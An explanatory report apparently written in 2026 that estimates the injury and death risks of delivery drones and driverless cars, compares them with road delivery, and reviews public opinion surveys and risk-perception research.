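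Zipline and Wing, a sister company of Google, had together completed more than 2 million deliveries worldwide by November 2025, according to FLYING. If none of those deliveries had seriously hurt anyone, the upper limit on the companies' combined rate of serious injury would be 1.5 per million deliveries. The combined total doesn't give a separate rate for either company. Manna, an Irish operator, has reported hundreds of thousands of deliveries, too few to say much about rare injuries.

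Zipline also advertises more than 100 million autonomous miles with no serious injuries. If true, this is the strongest safety record of any delivery-drone company, with an upper limit of about 3 serious injuries per 100 million miles. But the claim comes from the company, and many of the miles were medical deliveries in Rwanda and Ghana, often over thinly populated country. It doesn't show how safe an MK30 is in a suburban backyard. The MK30 also comes closer to wires and people, because it descends to about 13 feet to drop parcels, while Wing's drones and Zipline's newer ones lower them on a line.

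### Estimating the danger to people below

When accidents are too rare to count, regulators and engineers estimate the danger from its parts. A common formula is:

expected deaths per flight hour = crashes per flight hour × area struck × people per unit of area × share of people not sheltered × chance that a hit kills

The first term is how often a drone comes down. Multiplying the area it hits by the density of people gives the average number of people in that area. The next term is the fraction of them who are not indoors or under something solid. The last term is the chance that a person who is hit dies.

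Here is an illustration for a drone like the MK30. Suppose an average flight lasts ten minutes, so that there are six flights to the hour. Amazon's 3 to 15 crashes per million deliveries then become 18 to 90 per million flight hours, and 50 is a reasonable middle value. The other values are assumptions: an area of 10 square meters, a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometer (0.001 per square meter), one person in ten outdoors, and an 80% chance that a hit kills. The result is:

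0.00005 × 10 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.00000004

That is 4 deaths per 100 million flight hours, or about 7 per billion deliveries. It would mean roughly one death in 70 years at Amazon's current pace, and about three a year if the company meets its goal of 500 million deliveries a year by 2030.

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the answer. An input's importance therefore depends on how uncertain it is. The table changes one input at a time.

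| Input | Value used | Plausible range | Deaths per 100 million flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million flight hours | 50 | 18 to 90 | 1.4 to 7 |
| Area struck (square meters) | 10 | 5 to 50 | 2 to 20 |
| People per square kilometer | 1,000 | 100 to 10,000 | 0.4 to 40 |
| Share not sheltered | 10% | 2% to 100% | 0.8 to 40 |
| Chance that a hit kills | 80% | 50% to 100% | 2.5 to 5 |

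The number of people outdoors below the drone matters most. Over a school field at recess, with one child for every 50 square meters, the same crash rate would cause 800 deaths per 100 million flight hours, 200 times the suburban figure. An operator could reduce the danger more by routing its drones around such places than by halving its crash rate.

The chance that a hit kills differs greatly between drones, though it varies little for an MK30 because the aircraft is so heavy. ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the FAA, has studied this by dropping drones onto crash-test dummies. In one set of tests, a 2.7-pound plastic quadcopter posed very little risk of serious head injury, while a block of wood or steel of the same weight, at about the same speed, made one nearly certain. The quadcopter bends and breaks on impact, which absorbs much of the energy that would otherwise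 go into the head. ASSURE also warned of neck injuries and propeller cuts.

This is reassuring about very light drones, but not about the MK30. ASSURE later tested drones of up to about 13 pounds, which covers Wing's standard aircraft but is far below the MK30's 80 pounds. Ignoring air resistance, an 80-pound drone falling 200 feet would hit with about 150 times the energy of the quadcopter in the dummy tests. In its report on the crash of a much larger uncrewed aircraft, the AAIB warned that even a small drone falling a few meters could kill someone it struck.

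The formula assumes that crashes happen at random along the route, with an average number of people below, and the table doesn't reflect this weakness. Two of Amazon's five accidents happened just after the drone dropped a parcel in a backyard, where the customer may well be standing to watch. Amazon's estimated risk could therefore be several times too low, although a drone that has just begun to climb hits with less energy.

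With these inputs, a crash has about a 1 in 1,250 chance of killing someone. Five accidents without a death match the formula's prediction, but five is too few to test it well. Even if 45% of such accidents caused a serious injury, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no serious injuries in five accidents.

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority uses reasoning of this kind when it decides what to permit. In November 2026, less than four months after the crash in the Darlington garden, it gave Amazon SAIL 4 approval, which widened the service to about 8,000 customers, according to The STAT Trade Times' *Amazon Prime Air secures world's first SAIL 4 approval in the UK* (2026). SAIL is a six-level scale of how much assurance an operator must provide, and level 4 corresponds to losing control no more than once in 10,000 flight hours. The rough range above, one crash in 11,000 to 56,000 hours, is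 within that limit, though one in 11,000 is only just within it. Losses of control that don't end in a crash would also count toward the limit.

### Compared with a delivery by road

Whether drone delivery is safer than road delivery depends on which trip it replaces. The comparison below uses the crash rates given earlier for human drivers in cities where Waymo operates, so it probably overstates the danger of driving in a quiet suburb.

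Human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's benchmark, or 19 per million five-mile round trips to the store. Amazon's upper limit for 2026 is 3 to 15 injuries per million drone deliveries. If no injury has gone unreported, there is already some evidence that a drone delivery is less likely to injure anyone than a special trip by car.

Delivery vans are much harder for drones to beat on safety. If a van delivers 150 parcels on a 60-mile route, it drives only 0.4 miles per parcel, which works out to about 1.5 injury crashes per million parcels. Amazon's record is far too short to show that its drones do better. Taking one parcel off a van that is going down the street anyway also saves almost no driving. Some drone orders presumably replace no trip, because the customer would otherwise have bought the item with the weekly groceries.

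The only estimate of deaths from delivery drones comes from the formula, which gives 7 per billion deliveries. Cars are involved in about 110 fatal crashes per billion five-mile trips, and delivery vans in about 9 per billion parcels. The drone estimate is far lower than the car figure, but some of the less favorable assumptions in the table would eliminate that advantage. The small difference between drones and vans means very little, because the drone estimate depends heavily on guesses.

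Better evidence on drone safety could come fairly quickly. Human drivers have about 0.2 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, or roughly 1 per million five-mile trips. About 3 million drone deliveries without a serious injury would be enough to show a lower rate, and Amazon could make them in about 15 months at its current pace. Showing a lower rate than the van's would take about 35 million deliveries, or 16 years.

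### How safe the record shows them to be

Amazon's drones have crashed a handful of times in at least 200,000 deliveries, without a known serious injury, so the risk of injury from any one delivery is probably low. This record doesn't show that the drones are safer than vans or that deaths will stay rare as the service grows. No full list of crashes is available to compare with the delivery totals of Wing, Zipline and Manna.

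The safety case for Waymo is stronger than the one for delivery drones, partly because Waymo's record is much longer. Its published mileage and mandatory crash reports also allow a fair comparison with human drivers, while the drone totals are round numbers from press offices. The NTSB also declined to investigate the Waco drone crash, which it classed as a "non-action event." A year later, a similar cable strike put a drone through a garage's shingles. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) lists the NTSB among the agencies investigating the later crash.

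Better figures would be especially useful now. *For Drone Deliveries in Flight, Local Policy in the US* (Kaye, 2026) reports that American companies still need FAA waivers to fly drones out of their operators' sight, but that a proposed rule would make such flights much easier. *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas* (Daleo) reports that the pilots' association has cited Amazon's crashes as grounds for caution about the rule, which would rely more on automatic systems to avoid other aircraft. The FAA could require companies to publish their flight hours, deliveries and every unplanned landing as a condition of approval. Outsiders could then calculate a crash rate for each company before its flights multiply.

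## What surveys say people think

Most people in the United States and Britain tell pollsters they would be uneasy in a driverless car. Favorable answers about delivery drones range from 13% to 87%, depending on who asks, where, and how the question is worded. These surveys mostly measure unease, willingness and support, and very few asked how dangerous people think the machines are.

### Comfort with driverless cars

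Pew surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. Bishop reports that 71% would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, 16% would be somewhat comfortable, and 7% would be extremely or very comfortable. Of all adults, 43% chose "not at all comfortable." Only 5% had ever ridden in a driverless car.

Batur and Pendyala, in *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, got a similar result from a survey of 8,567 adults at about the same time. About 25% would feel comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car. People were no more at ease outside the car, with 22% comfortable walking or cycling near one and 25% driving alongside one. Only 16% would be comfortable sharing a ride with strangers, but that worry is more about the strangers than the car.

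Unease is common in other countries too. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, found that 57% of adults across 29 countries were uncomfortable with the idea of riding in a driverless car. People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than most, and people in the Philippines were the least comfortable. But differences between countries accounted for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes toward the uses of AI in the survey, and the rest was among people in the same country. Some of the interviews date from late 2022, before most of Waymo's growth.

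In November 2026, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* reported that Britons were the most wary of the eight publics, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, adds that British people fear job losses most, which means that the most wary public in the survey was not worried mainly about crashes. Jervis's title overstates the result, since YouGov compared only eight countries and Britain wasn't among the 29 that Bautista and her colleagues studied.

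Most Londoners felt uncomfortable with self-driving cars, though they tended to believe that the cars would one day be as safe as human-driven ones, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* But most would be comfortable on self-driving trains, especially with a staff member on board, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology*.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety surveyed about 2,000 drivers each summer for *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), which is separate from AAA's annual poll on fear. Over the period, drivers became more comfortable with fully automated subways and trains, but less comfortable with robotaxis and with fully automated buses and privately owned cars. Their trust in driver assistance to avoid a crash rose, while their trust in self-driving cars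 to do so fell.

The AAA Foundation asked about Level 5 vehicles, which it defined as completely self-driving anywhere at any time. No company offers such a car, and Waymo's are Level 4, so the decline does not measure opinions of Waymo. The researchers also showed respondents a video about the levels of automation, then excluded those who had no driver's license or still understood little. The trend therefore describes relatively well-informed drivers and omits people who can't drive, some of whom have the most to gain from a robotaxi.

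Opinion may have recovered slightly since then. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025), 26% of Americans surveyed in March 2025 were very or somewhat enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars. That share was 25% when YouGov repeated the question in September, and 32% in May 2026, in *Driverless Cars* (2026). The rise to 32% is a little larger than chance would usually produce in samples of about 1,100 people, but a single rise is not enough to establish a trend.

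YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that in 2026 Americans' impression of the Waymo brand declined while consideration, the share who would think of using it, accelerated. Both can happen at once because, as Waymo opens in more cities, more people can realistically consider a ride and more people who will never take one hear about its mistakes. One person could also think worse of the company and still book a ride.

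### Opinions of delivery drones

The surveys of drone delivery are older, and each has a different weakness. In June 2016, before Americans could order home deliveries by drone, the inspector general of the US Postal Service surveyed 1,207 adults from an online panel. The resulting report, *Public Perception of Drone Delivery in the United States* (2016), shows that 44% liked the idea, 34% disliked it and 23% were neutral. When asked whether deliveries would be safe, 32% agreed and 37% disagreed. Even among people who liked the idea, about four in ten did not agree that it would be safe.

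Eight years later, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university group that argues for regulating the industry, polled 1,031 adults and found much less enthusiasm (*Americans are worried about unregulated drone delivery services*, 2024). Of those polled, 70% chose a statement of concern about drones in their neighborhood, 74% were concerned about delivery workers losing their jobs, and 66% didn't want drones taking images of their homes. Asked about a bill to allow many more delivery drones, 51% opposed it, 13% supported it and 36% did neither.

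The most favorable result comes from Christiansburg, a Virginia town of about 22,000 people where Wing had been delivering to homes since October 2019. Virginia Tech's *Perspectives on drone delivery* reports that 87% of 821 area residents surveyed in November 2020 liked the idea of drone delivery, including 53% who liked it "a great deal," while 7% disliked it. In the same survey, 89% had used the service or were likely to if they could.

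Wing paid to distribute the survey, and Virginia Tech had worked with the company since 2016. The researchers mailed invitations to 13,774 households and advertised on Facebook. At most about 6% of the households answered. About 62% of respondents had a bachelor's degree, compared with a third of Americans. The survey took place during the pandemic, and 58% of respondents said the pandemic had improved their opinion of delivery without human contact.

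These weaknesses probably inflate the result, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. If the town had been split evenly between people who liked the idea and everyone else, supporters would have had to be nearly seven times as likely to respond to yield 87%. If they were twice as likely to respond, true support would still have been about 77%. The larger doubt is whether the result applies to a busy service. Wing averaged 57 orders a week in Christiansburg in 2020, while Amazon's drones now make nearly 6,000 flights a day across all their sites.

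### How the wording changes the answers

Pollsters have asked about riding in a driverless car in several ways. Marist Poll's *Majority of Americans Not Likely to Ride in Self-Driving Taxi* (2025) asked how likely people would be to try a taxi service "such as Waymo." In Britain, YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 adults how willing they would be to ride in a driverless car if the cars were allowed on British roads. YouGov also asked another 1,000 how much they trusted driverless taxis.

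| Survey | Subject of the question | Favorable | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop, US, February 2026 | Comfort riding in a driverless car | 23% | 71% |
| Marist Poll, US, July 2025 | Likelihood of trying a self-driving taxi | At most 44% | 56% |
| YouGov, US, May 2026 | Feeling safe as a passenger | 29% | 61% |
| YouGov, US, May 2026 | Wanting to ride, given the chance (includes 4% who already had) | 36% | 55% |
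| YouGov, US, May 2026 | Allowing driverless taxis in one's own city or town | 31% | 51% |
| YouGov, US, May 2026 | Whether a driverless car is safer to ride in now than one driven by an average person | 7% | 65% |
| YouGov, Britain, January 2026 | Willingness to be a passenger | 23% | 68% |
| YouGov, Britain | Trust in driverless taxis | 17% | 79% |

The four American YouGov results come from the same 1,112 people in the same week, so differences between samples can't explain why the favorable share ranges from 7% to 36%. Only 7% thought the car was safer than an average driver and 12% saw no difference, but 36% would take a ride or already had. So at least 17% of adults would ride, or already had, without believing the car was even as safe as an average driver. They may be curious, or think both options are safe enough.

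Driverless taxis look less popular when surveys ask people to choose between them and taxis with human drivers than when surveys ask whether people would be willing to ride in one. In Britain, 85% of respondents told YouGov they would pick a taxi with a human driver if price and convenience were the same. Someone who prefers a human driver may still be willing to take a driverless taxi when it is cheaper or arrives sooner.

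Survey results also depend on whether people are offered a middle option. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports that 67% of San Francisco voters supported letting driverless vehicles carry passengers in the city, and 29% opposed it. GrowSF, a local advocacy group, gave people four degrees of support and opposition, with no middle option. A later San Francisco Chronicle poll, republished by Mass Transit, allowed for mixed feelings, and 42% of voters called the cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% were ambivalent. Much of GrowSF's majority, and some of the opposition, may have been people with mixed feelings who had to pick a side, so the lower support in the later poll probably doesn't mean the city had turned against the cars.

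People in the Vanderbilt poll had to choose between "I'm concerned that many drones will disturb my neighborhood and may be unsafe" and "I am not worried about more drones and prefer frequent package delivery." Anyone worried about only noise or only accidents had to pick the first statement. Neither statement fits someone who has no worries but rarely orders anything. The 70% who chose the first statement therefore can't be counted as people who think drones are dangerous.

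Vanderbilt's question about the bill gave arguments on both sides, but they were not evenly matched. Respondents were told that supporters thought the bill might help the aviation industry grow and compete with other countries, while opponents thought that lots of drones might threaten safety and privacy and be a nuisance to neighborhoods. The only benefits listed were to an industry, with no mention of faster deliveries, while the harms were close to the respondent's home. If the published order of the questions is the order people saw, they had also just answered four questions about cameras, disturbance, corporate power and lost jobs. The 51% opposition to the bill is therefore better evidence of how people respond to the issue when it is presented this way than of what they thought beforehand.

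Lists of possible harms can have a similar effect, because people may tick a box only to agree that something could happen. The postal inspector general's survey let people tick every concern that applied, and half ticked that a drone might malfunction and injure someone. When people with at least one concern had to name the biggest, only 16% chose injury, fewer than the 22% who chose damage to the package. Privacy, which 31% had ticked on the longer list, was the biggest concern for 4%.

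People rated the idea before they saw the list of options, so the list can't explain the low support in that survey. But the survey may have undercounted concern about noise, which was not on the list. Anyone worried about it had to write it in under "other," which only 4% ticked.

In Christiansburg, researchers asked an open question: "What are the negative parts of drone delivery in your opinion?" *When the Drone Is in Your Backyard*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that noise was the most common answer, given by 17% of respondents, so privacy and safety each came up less often. In a 2019 national survey that asked about specific concerns, 71% were concerned about privacy and 68% about safety.

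Part of that gap must come from the format, since people forget to write down concerns they would tick on a list. Part may come from living with real drones, which people can hear but which seldom crash. Virginia Tech argues that naming risks can prime people to dwell on them, citing a survey that asked whether drones "will cause a serious accident sooner or later." That is a poor question, because a person could also agree with it about bicycles. But a separate national sample can't show how much the wording mattered in Christiansburg. The researchers could have tested this by giving a random half of their respondents a list of risks and the other half a blank space.

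Answers to open-ended questions suggest that some people have noticed driverless cars' safety record. When GrowSF asked 539 San Francisco supporters of the cars to explain their view in their own words, the most common answer, given by 30%, was that the cars were safer than human driving. When YouGov gave adults nationally a list of possible advantages over a human-driven taxi, only 17% chose "fewer accidents", while 45% chose not having to tip. The difference in safety responses is striking because GrowSF's respondents had to think of safety without a prompt, though they already favored the cars.

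### Does experience reduce fear?

In a Pew survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. The experience of riding may not explain this difference, because people who are already comfortable with driverless cars are more likely to choose to ride in one.

Selection alone could produce the whole gap, without riding changing anyone's mind, if very comfortable people were about nine times as likely as others to ride. Out of every 1,000 adults, about 50 had ridden, and 20 of those were very comfortable. About 930 had not ridden, and 46 or 47 of those were very comfortable. So about 30% of very comfortable people had ridden (20 of about 67), compared with 3% of the others (30 of about 913).

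A ninefold difference is large but not implausible. Batur and Pendyala found that 12.8% of people aged 25 to 44 had ridden, compared with 1.1% of those 65 and older, which is a larger ratio from age alone. People with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely to have ridden as people with some college. Younger and more educated people also said they were more comfortable. These figures fit selection alone, but they fit a mixture of selection and real reassurance just as well, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

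In the 2016 postal survey, 75% of people who had heard a lot about drone delivery liked the idea, compared with 24% of those who had heard nothing. Experience could hardly have caused this gap, because there was almost no service for anyone to have tried. News about drones may have won some people over, but enthusiasts also read more about drones.

Surveying the same people twice partly avoids this problem. *Acceptance and Trust* (2023) tested 31 drivers before and after their first contact with an automated car in real traffic. Their average trust score rose from 4.84 to 6.12 and their mistrust fell from 2.55 to 2.03, a large change for a first drive. But they sat at the wheel rather than riding as passengers in a driverless car, and the study had no comparison group that filled in the questionnaire twice without a drive. People who agree to such a study may also be unusually open to being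 impressed.

A longer comparison showed the opposite. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety happened to have answers from 316 drivers at least once in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025 about which level of automation they would be most comfortable owning. The number who chose Level 4 or 5, cars that drive themselves, fell from 107 to 80. Of the original 107, 54 later chose a lower level, while 27 other drivers moved up from lower levels.

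Some movement toward the middle is expected, because a person at the top of a scale can only go down, but that alone wouldn't make twice as many people leave the top as join it. Aging might account for some of the difference, since drivers over 60 tend to prefer driver assistance. The 316 drivers also aren't representative, and the full annual samples show no significant decline in the preference for Levels 4 and 5. Five years of news and expanding service didn't win the 316 over. The foundation didn't report which of them had ever taken a driverless ride, so the figures don't show whether a ride would have.

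Comparing places avoids relying on people to sort themselves into riders and non-riders. In San Francisco, support for driverless passenger service rose from 44% of voters in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, and strong opposition fell from 35% to 16%, according to GrowSF. The AAA Foundation's national figures show comfort with robotaxis falling from 2019 to 2025, so a national rise in acceptance doesn't obviously explain the change. This is probably the best evidence that living among the cars can make people accept them.

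GrowSF's polls can't show that familiarity increased support. Cruise, the company that had caused the most alarm, stopped driverless service in October 2023, weeks after the first poll, so voters in 2025 were no longer judging its cars. They may have been responding to a better service as well as to more exposure. San Francisco voters are also unusual, and GrowSF asked about support rather than unease.

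Driverless cars also operate in Los Angeles, but only 9% of respondents to the University of Southern California's LABarometer survey rated them safe or very safe from accidents and injuries. The survey covered 1,280 county residents between February and May 2026, and only 5% had used a driverless ride service in the past year. Evidently, having a service somewhere in a county of about ten million people isn't enough to build public confidence.

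Worry also differs by region. In the May 2026 YouGov survey, 22% of people in the West were very worried about the use of driverless cars, compared with 44% in the Northeast. Driverless ride services are concentrated in the West, so familiarity may explain some of the difference. Most Westerners did not move there to be near these services, but companies had reasons to launch in places with mild weather and a welcoming public, so people there may have been less worried to begin with.

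Contact with a machine can also give people new complaints. In Christiansburg, residents who had seen or heard a drone were more likely to mention noise. Yet 75% of those who mentioned it felt positive about drone delivery, and 61% said they were likely to use it, according to Issues in Science and Technology. They may have tolerated the noise because there were so few flights, and people living near busier drone bases have since complained. Only 16% of the respondents had received a delivery, so the survey mostly reflects the views of people who knew of the service from the media or from noticing drones overhead.

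The Christiansburg researchers called for surveys before and after a launch. The ideal study would follow the same people over time in a town that is about to get a service and in a similar town that isn't. Researchers could measure the effect of riding by offering free rides to a random half of a sample, then comparing everyone who got the offer, including those who declined it, with everyone who didn't.

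### Comfort is not an estimate of danger

The May 2026 YouGov survey comes closest to measuring how dangerous people think driverless cars are. In it, 65% thought a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in than a driverless one, 61% thought it was safer to meet at a crosswalk, and 72% thought they drove more safely than a driverless car.

Waymo's crash record suggests that its driverless cars are safer than human drivers in the cities where it operates. Some of the 65% who chose the human driver may be picturing someone sober and attentive, or thinking of Tesla's cars rather than Waymo's. But only 7% chose the driverless car, probably because many people don't know Waymo's record or don't believe it.

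People were less pessimistic about the future. Thirty-four percent expected more road deaths and injuries if driverless cars became widespread, while 21% expected fewer, 16% no difference and 29% weren't sure. Asked which would be safer in 50 years, 34% chose the average human driver and 30% the driverless car. So at least 31% of adults think human drivers are safer today but don't expect widespread driverless cars to increase deaths and injuries.

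In the 2021 Pew survey, by contrast, more people expected a fall in casualties than a rise. Expectations may have worsened while Waymo was building up its record. But Pew and YouGov recruit their panels differently, and YouGov offered a "not sure" option, which would shrink both groups but wouldn't obviously change which was larger. The same pollster would need to ask the same question again to show whether expectations have changed.

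The gap in perceived safety can look much smaller when people rate each form of transport separately than when they compare them directly. When LABarometer asked people in Los Angeles for separate ratings, only 12% considered Uber and Lyft safe from accidents. The difference from the 9% for driverless cars was not statistically significant, and even private vehicles got only 27%. More people considered driverless cars safe from harassment and crime (23%) than Uber and Lyft (17%). Almost the whole difference came from women, 21% of whom considered the driverless service safe, compared with 13% for a service with a driver. For a woman going home alone at night, the human driver may be the larger danger, but crash rates don't count harassment or crime.

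None of these surveys asked people to estimate an accident rate. YouGov's question yields only a ranking, so a person who thinks driverless cars are 1% more dangerous gives the same answer as one who thinks they crash ten times as often. To measure how wrong people are about the risk, a pollster would have to ask them to estimate crashes per million miles for both driverless cars and human drivers, since they may be just as wrong about human drivers. The postal survey asked only whether drone deliveries "would be safe," without specifying a comparison.

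## Studies of why some hazards frighten people more than others

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out how much danger people will accept by looking at what they already did, rather than asking them. He reasoned that if people keep driving and flying at a known death rate, they presumably find the benefits worth the risk. Economists call this method revealed preference.

Starr estimated the risk of death and the dollar benefit of several activities and plotted one against the other. The activities people choose fell along one curve, and those that society largely imposes on them fell along another, with risks about a thousand times lower. He took this as a sign that the public will accept far greater risks when they are voluntary. If the same ratio held for delivery drones, a household that never orders drone deliveries would accept only a thousandth of the risk that a customer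 accepts.

Starr's data don't support the number. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, point out that his involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so he could have put that point anywhere along the benefit axis. Otway and Cohen dropped it and fitted new curves, in which involuntary risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit and voluntary risk with the 1.8 power. Each doubling of the benefit would shrink the gap between these curves about twentyfold until they crossed, so no single factor separates them.

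The individual data points were also uncertain. Starr estimated the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person, based on its share of the energy used to produce the national product. Otway and Cohen used the industry's sales and estimated about $100, though they don't claim that their figure is the right one.

Otway and Cohen also doubted that taking part in an activity shows consent to its risks. Car travel became far more common as it became safer, but incomes roughly quadrupled over the same period, so people may have driven more because they could afford cars. Accident records also show the actual risks, not what people believed about them at the time. Otway and Cohen still thought that choice and personal control affect which risks people accept, but they rejected the idea that a formula could express how much.

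### Nine ratings and two factors

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues (1978) instead asked people directly. Their respondents were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters (a civic group) and their husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013, and the ratings they published let readers follow the method step by step.

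Respondents considered 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. One group judged the risk of dying from each, giving the least risky a 10 and scoring the others in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice the risk. Another group judged the benefits in the same way. Everyone then rated all 30 on nine traits, using scales from 1 to 7.

Many of the traits go together. For example, when people rate a risk as new, they usually also rate it as poorly understood by those exposed to it. Factor analysis, a statistical method, finds such groups of traits and replaces each group with a single score. Two factors captured 80% of the variation in the averaged ratings in 1978 and 84% in 2013. Slovic's 1987 review of this research calls the factors dread risk and unknown risk. In the 2013 data, a hazard scores high on dread risk if people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic, likely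 to be fatal and frightening at a gut level, and to a lesser extent if they see it as involuntary. It scores high on unknown risk if people see it as new, poorly understood and delayed in its effects.

Nuclear power's place on the resulting map is calculated from its nine ratings. Its rating for control, for example, was 2.19, compared with an average of 4.32 across hazards. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation, 0.90, puts nuclear power 2.37 standard deviations below average. Control has a loading of −0.88 on the dread factor, a strong negative correlation. Multiplying −2.37 by −0.88 gives 2.09. Dividing that by 3.31, the sum of the nine squared loadings, gives control's contribution to nuclear power's dread score, 0.63. The same calculation for the other traits produces the rest of the table.

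| Trait, with the ends of its scale | Nuclear power | Average of all 30 | Added to dread score | Added to unknown score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary (1) to involuntary (7) | 5.08 | 2.85 | +0.44 | +0.34 |
| Immediate (1) to delayed (7) | 4.39 | 3.59 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Known (1) or unknown (7) to those exposed | 3.59 | 2.99 | +0.01 | +0.14 |
| Known (1) or unknown (7) to science | 2.47 | 2.40 | −0.01 | +0.04 |
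| Uncontrollable (1) to controllable (7) | 2.19 | 4.32 | +0.63 | +0.19 |
| New (1) to old (7) | 3.73 | 5.33 | +0.19 | +0.43 |
| Kills one at a time (1) or many at once (7) | 5.97 | 3.19 | +0.63 | −0.10 |
| Common (1) to dreaded (7) | 5.28 | 2.84 | +0.72 | −0.13 |
| Certain not to be fatal (1) or certain to be (7) | 5.71 | 4.16 | +0.33 | −0.27 |
| Total | | | 2.9 | 0.8 |

Nuclear power scores 2.9 standard deviations above the average hazard on dread and slightly above average on unknown risk. Motor vehicles score 0.3 standard deviations above average on dread and 0.7 below on unknown risk. Nuclear power was extreme on both factors in 1978, but by 2013 it ranked only tenth of the 30 hazards on unknown risk. Its risks had presumably become more familiar, though the study can't show why the rating fell.

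### Experts, lay people and nuclear power

*Rating the Risks*, an early paper from Slovic's group, compares how experts and three lay groups ranked the risks of 30 activities and technologies. Members of the League of Women Voters and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while members of the Active Club ranked it eighth. Experts judged it much less risky than the lay groups did.

The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each hazard kills in a year, while lay ratings followed it only moderately. For nuclear power, the difference seems to come from how many deaths lay people expected if the next year turned out to be disastrous. Almost 40% expected more than 10,000, and more than 25% expected at least 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2 million to 1 against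 it in a given year. That figure excludes later deaths from cancer, so the two estimates aren't fully comparable, but a gap that wide is mostly real disagreement.

The paper also reports that ratings of dread and deadliness, combined with people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the risk judgments of League members and students almost perfectly. None of the nine traits predicted the experts' judgments. Lay people and experts seem to have meant different things by "risk", but these results do not settle whether the lay meaning is a mistake.

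In the 2013 ratings, greater dread did not always go with higher perceived risk. Commercial aviation ranked second on dread, but its perceived risk was 34, compared with 50 for motor vehicles. Loewenstein and colleagues described this split between emotion and judgment.

Perceived risk did not always match judgments of whether the risk was acceptable. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, 77, yet the average respondent considered their current level of risk about acceptable. For motor vehicles, the average answer was that they should be five to eight times safer. This suggests that respondents did not accept the human driving record, but it is weak evidence. The average answer for skiing was that it should be 7 to 12 times safer, which seems to reflect a few extreme answers.

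The second factor is harder to interpret. In the 2013 data, hazards with a higher unknown score had *lower* perceived risk. Participants rated food coloring, which is poorly understood by the people who eat it, as one of the safest items, and firefighting, which is thoroughly understood, as one of the most dangerous. But when Fox-Glassman and Weber estimated the effects of all nine traits together, newness was associated with higher perceived risk when the other traits were held constant. That model is fragile because it uses nine overlapping traits and only 30 hazards, so the safest conclusion is that unfamiliarity doesn't reliably make a hazard frightening.

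### Feelings and memorable examples

The map shows which hazards people fear, but not how they arrive at a judgment. Slovic and his colleagues proposed that people often consult their feelings, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic. People who like a technology judge it both more useful and safer than people who dislike it do.

*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, published by Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues in 2000, reported two studies that tested the idea. People were already known to see less benefit in things they consider riskier. Actual risks and benefits should, if anything, rise together, because society has little reason to keep a technology that is both dangerous and useless. The first study found that the tendency grew stronger under time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis.

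In the second study, Finucane and her colleagues gave people information meant to make a technology seem better or worse. The technologies were nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, according to Slovic's *Affect, Reason, and Decision Making* (2009). People who read that the benefits were high lowered their estimate of the risk, and people who read that the risk was high lowered their estimate of the benefits.

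*Risky therefore not beneficial* (Efendic, 2021) describes two larger replications. The main result held up, except that telling people a technology had few benefits didn't change how risky they thought it was. So praising the convenience of drone delivery may well make people think it safer, even though they have learned nothing about crashes, but a household with no use for a drone won't necessarily think it more dangerous for that reason.

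Under the availability heuristic, people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1973 by reading out lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Afterwards, 80 of 99 people wrongly thought that the sex with the famous names had been more numerous.

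Sarah Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues applied the idea to danger in 1978. They told students and League members how many people one cause killed each year, and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 others. People thought accidents killed about as many Americans as disease, but disease killed roughly fifteen times as many. Accidents are more memorable and get more coverage. This study is weaker evidence than the one with names, because the researchers didn't control what people remembered.

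People are likely to recall a fatal driverless-car crash more easily than any of the thousands of ordinary fatal crashes in the same year, and they have little reason to remember safe trips. News coverage can strengthen this effect, a process researchers call the social amplification of risk.

### What the traits predict for drones and driverless cars

The same aircraft or car is a chosen risk for one person and an imposed risk for another, so a machine has no single place on the map of hazards.

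| Trait | Drone customer | Person under the flight path | Driverless-car passenger | Pedestrian nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly not |
| Controllable | Hardly, apart from staying indoors | Hardly | No | Partly, as with any car |
| Known to science | Thin accident record | Thin accident record | Well for Waymo, poorly for others | Well for Waymo, poorly for others |
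| Kills many at once | No | No | Rarely | Rarely |
| Fatal when it goes wrong | Often, if a heavy drone hits someone | Often, if a heavy drone hits someone | Seldom | More often than for a passenger |

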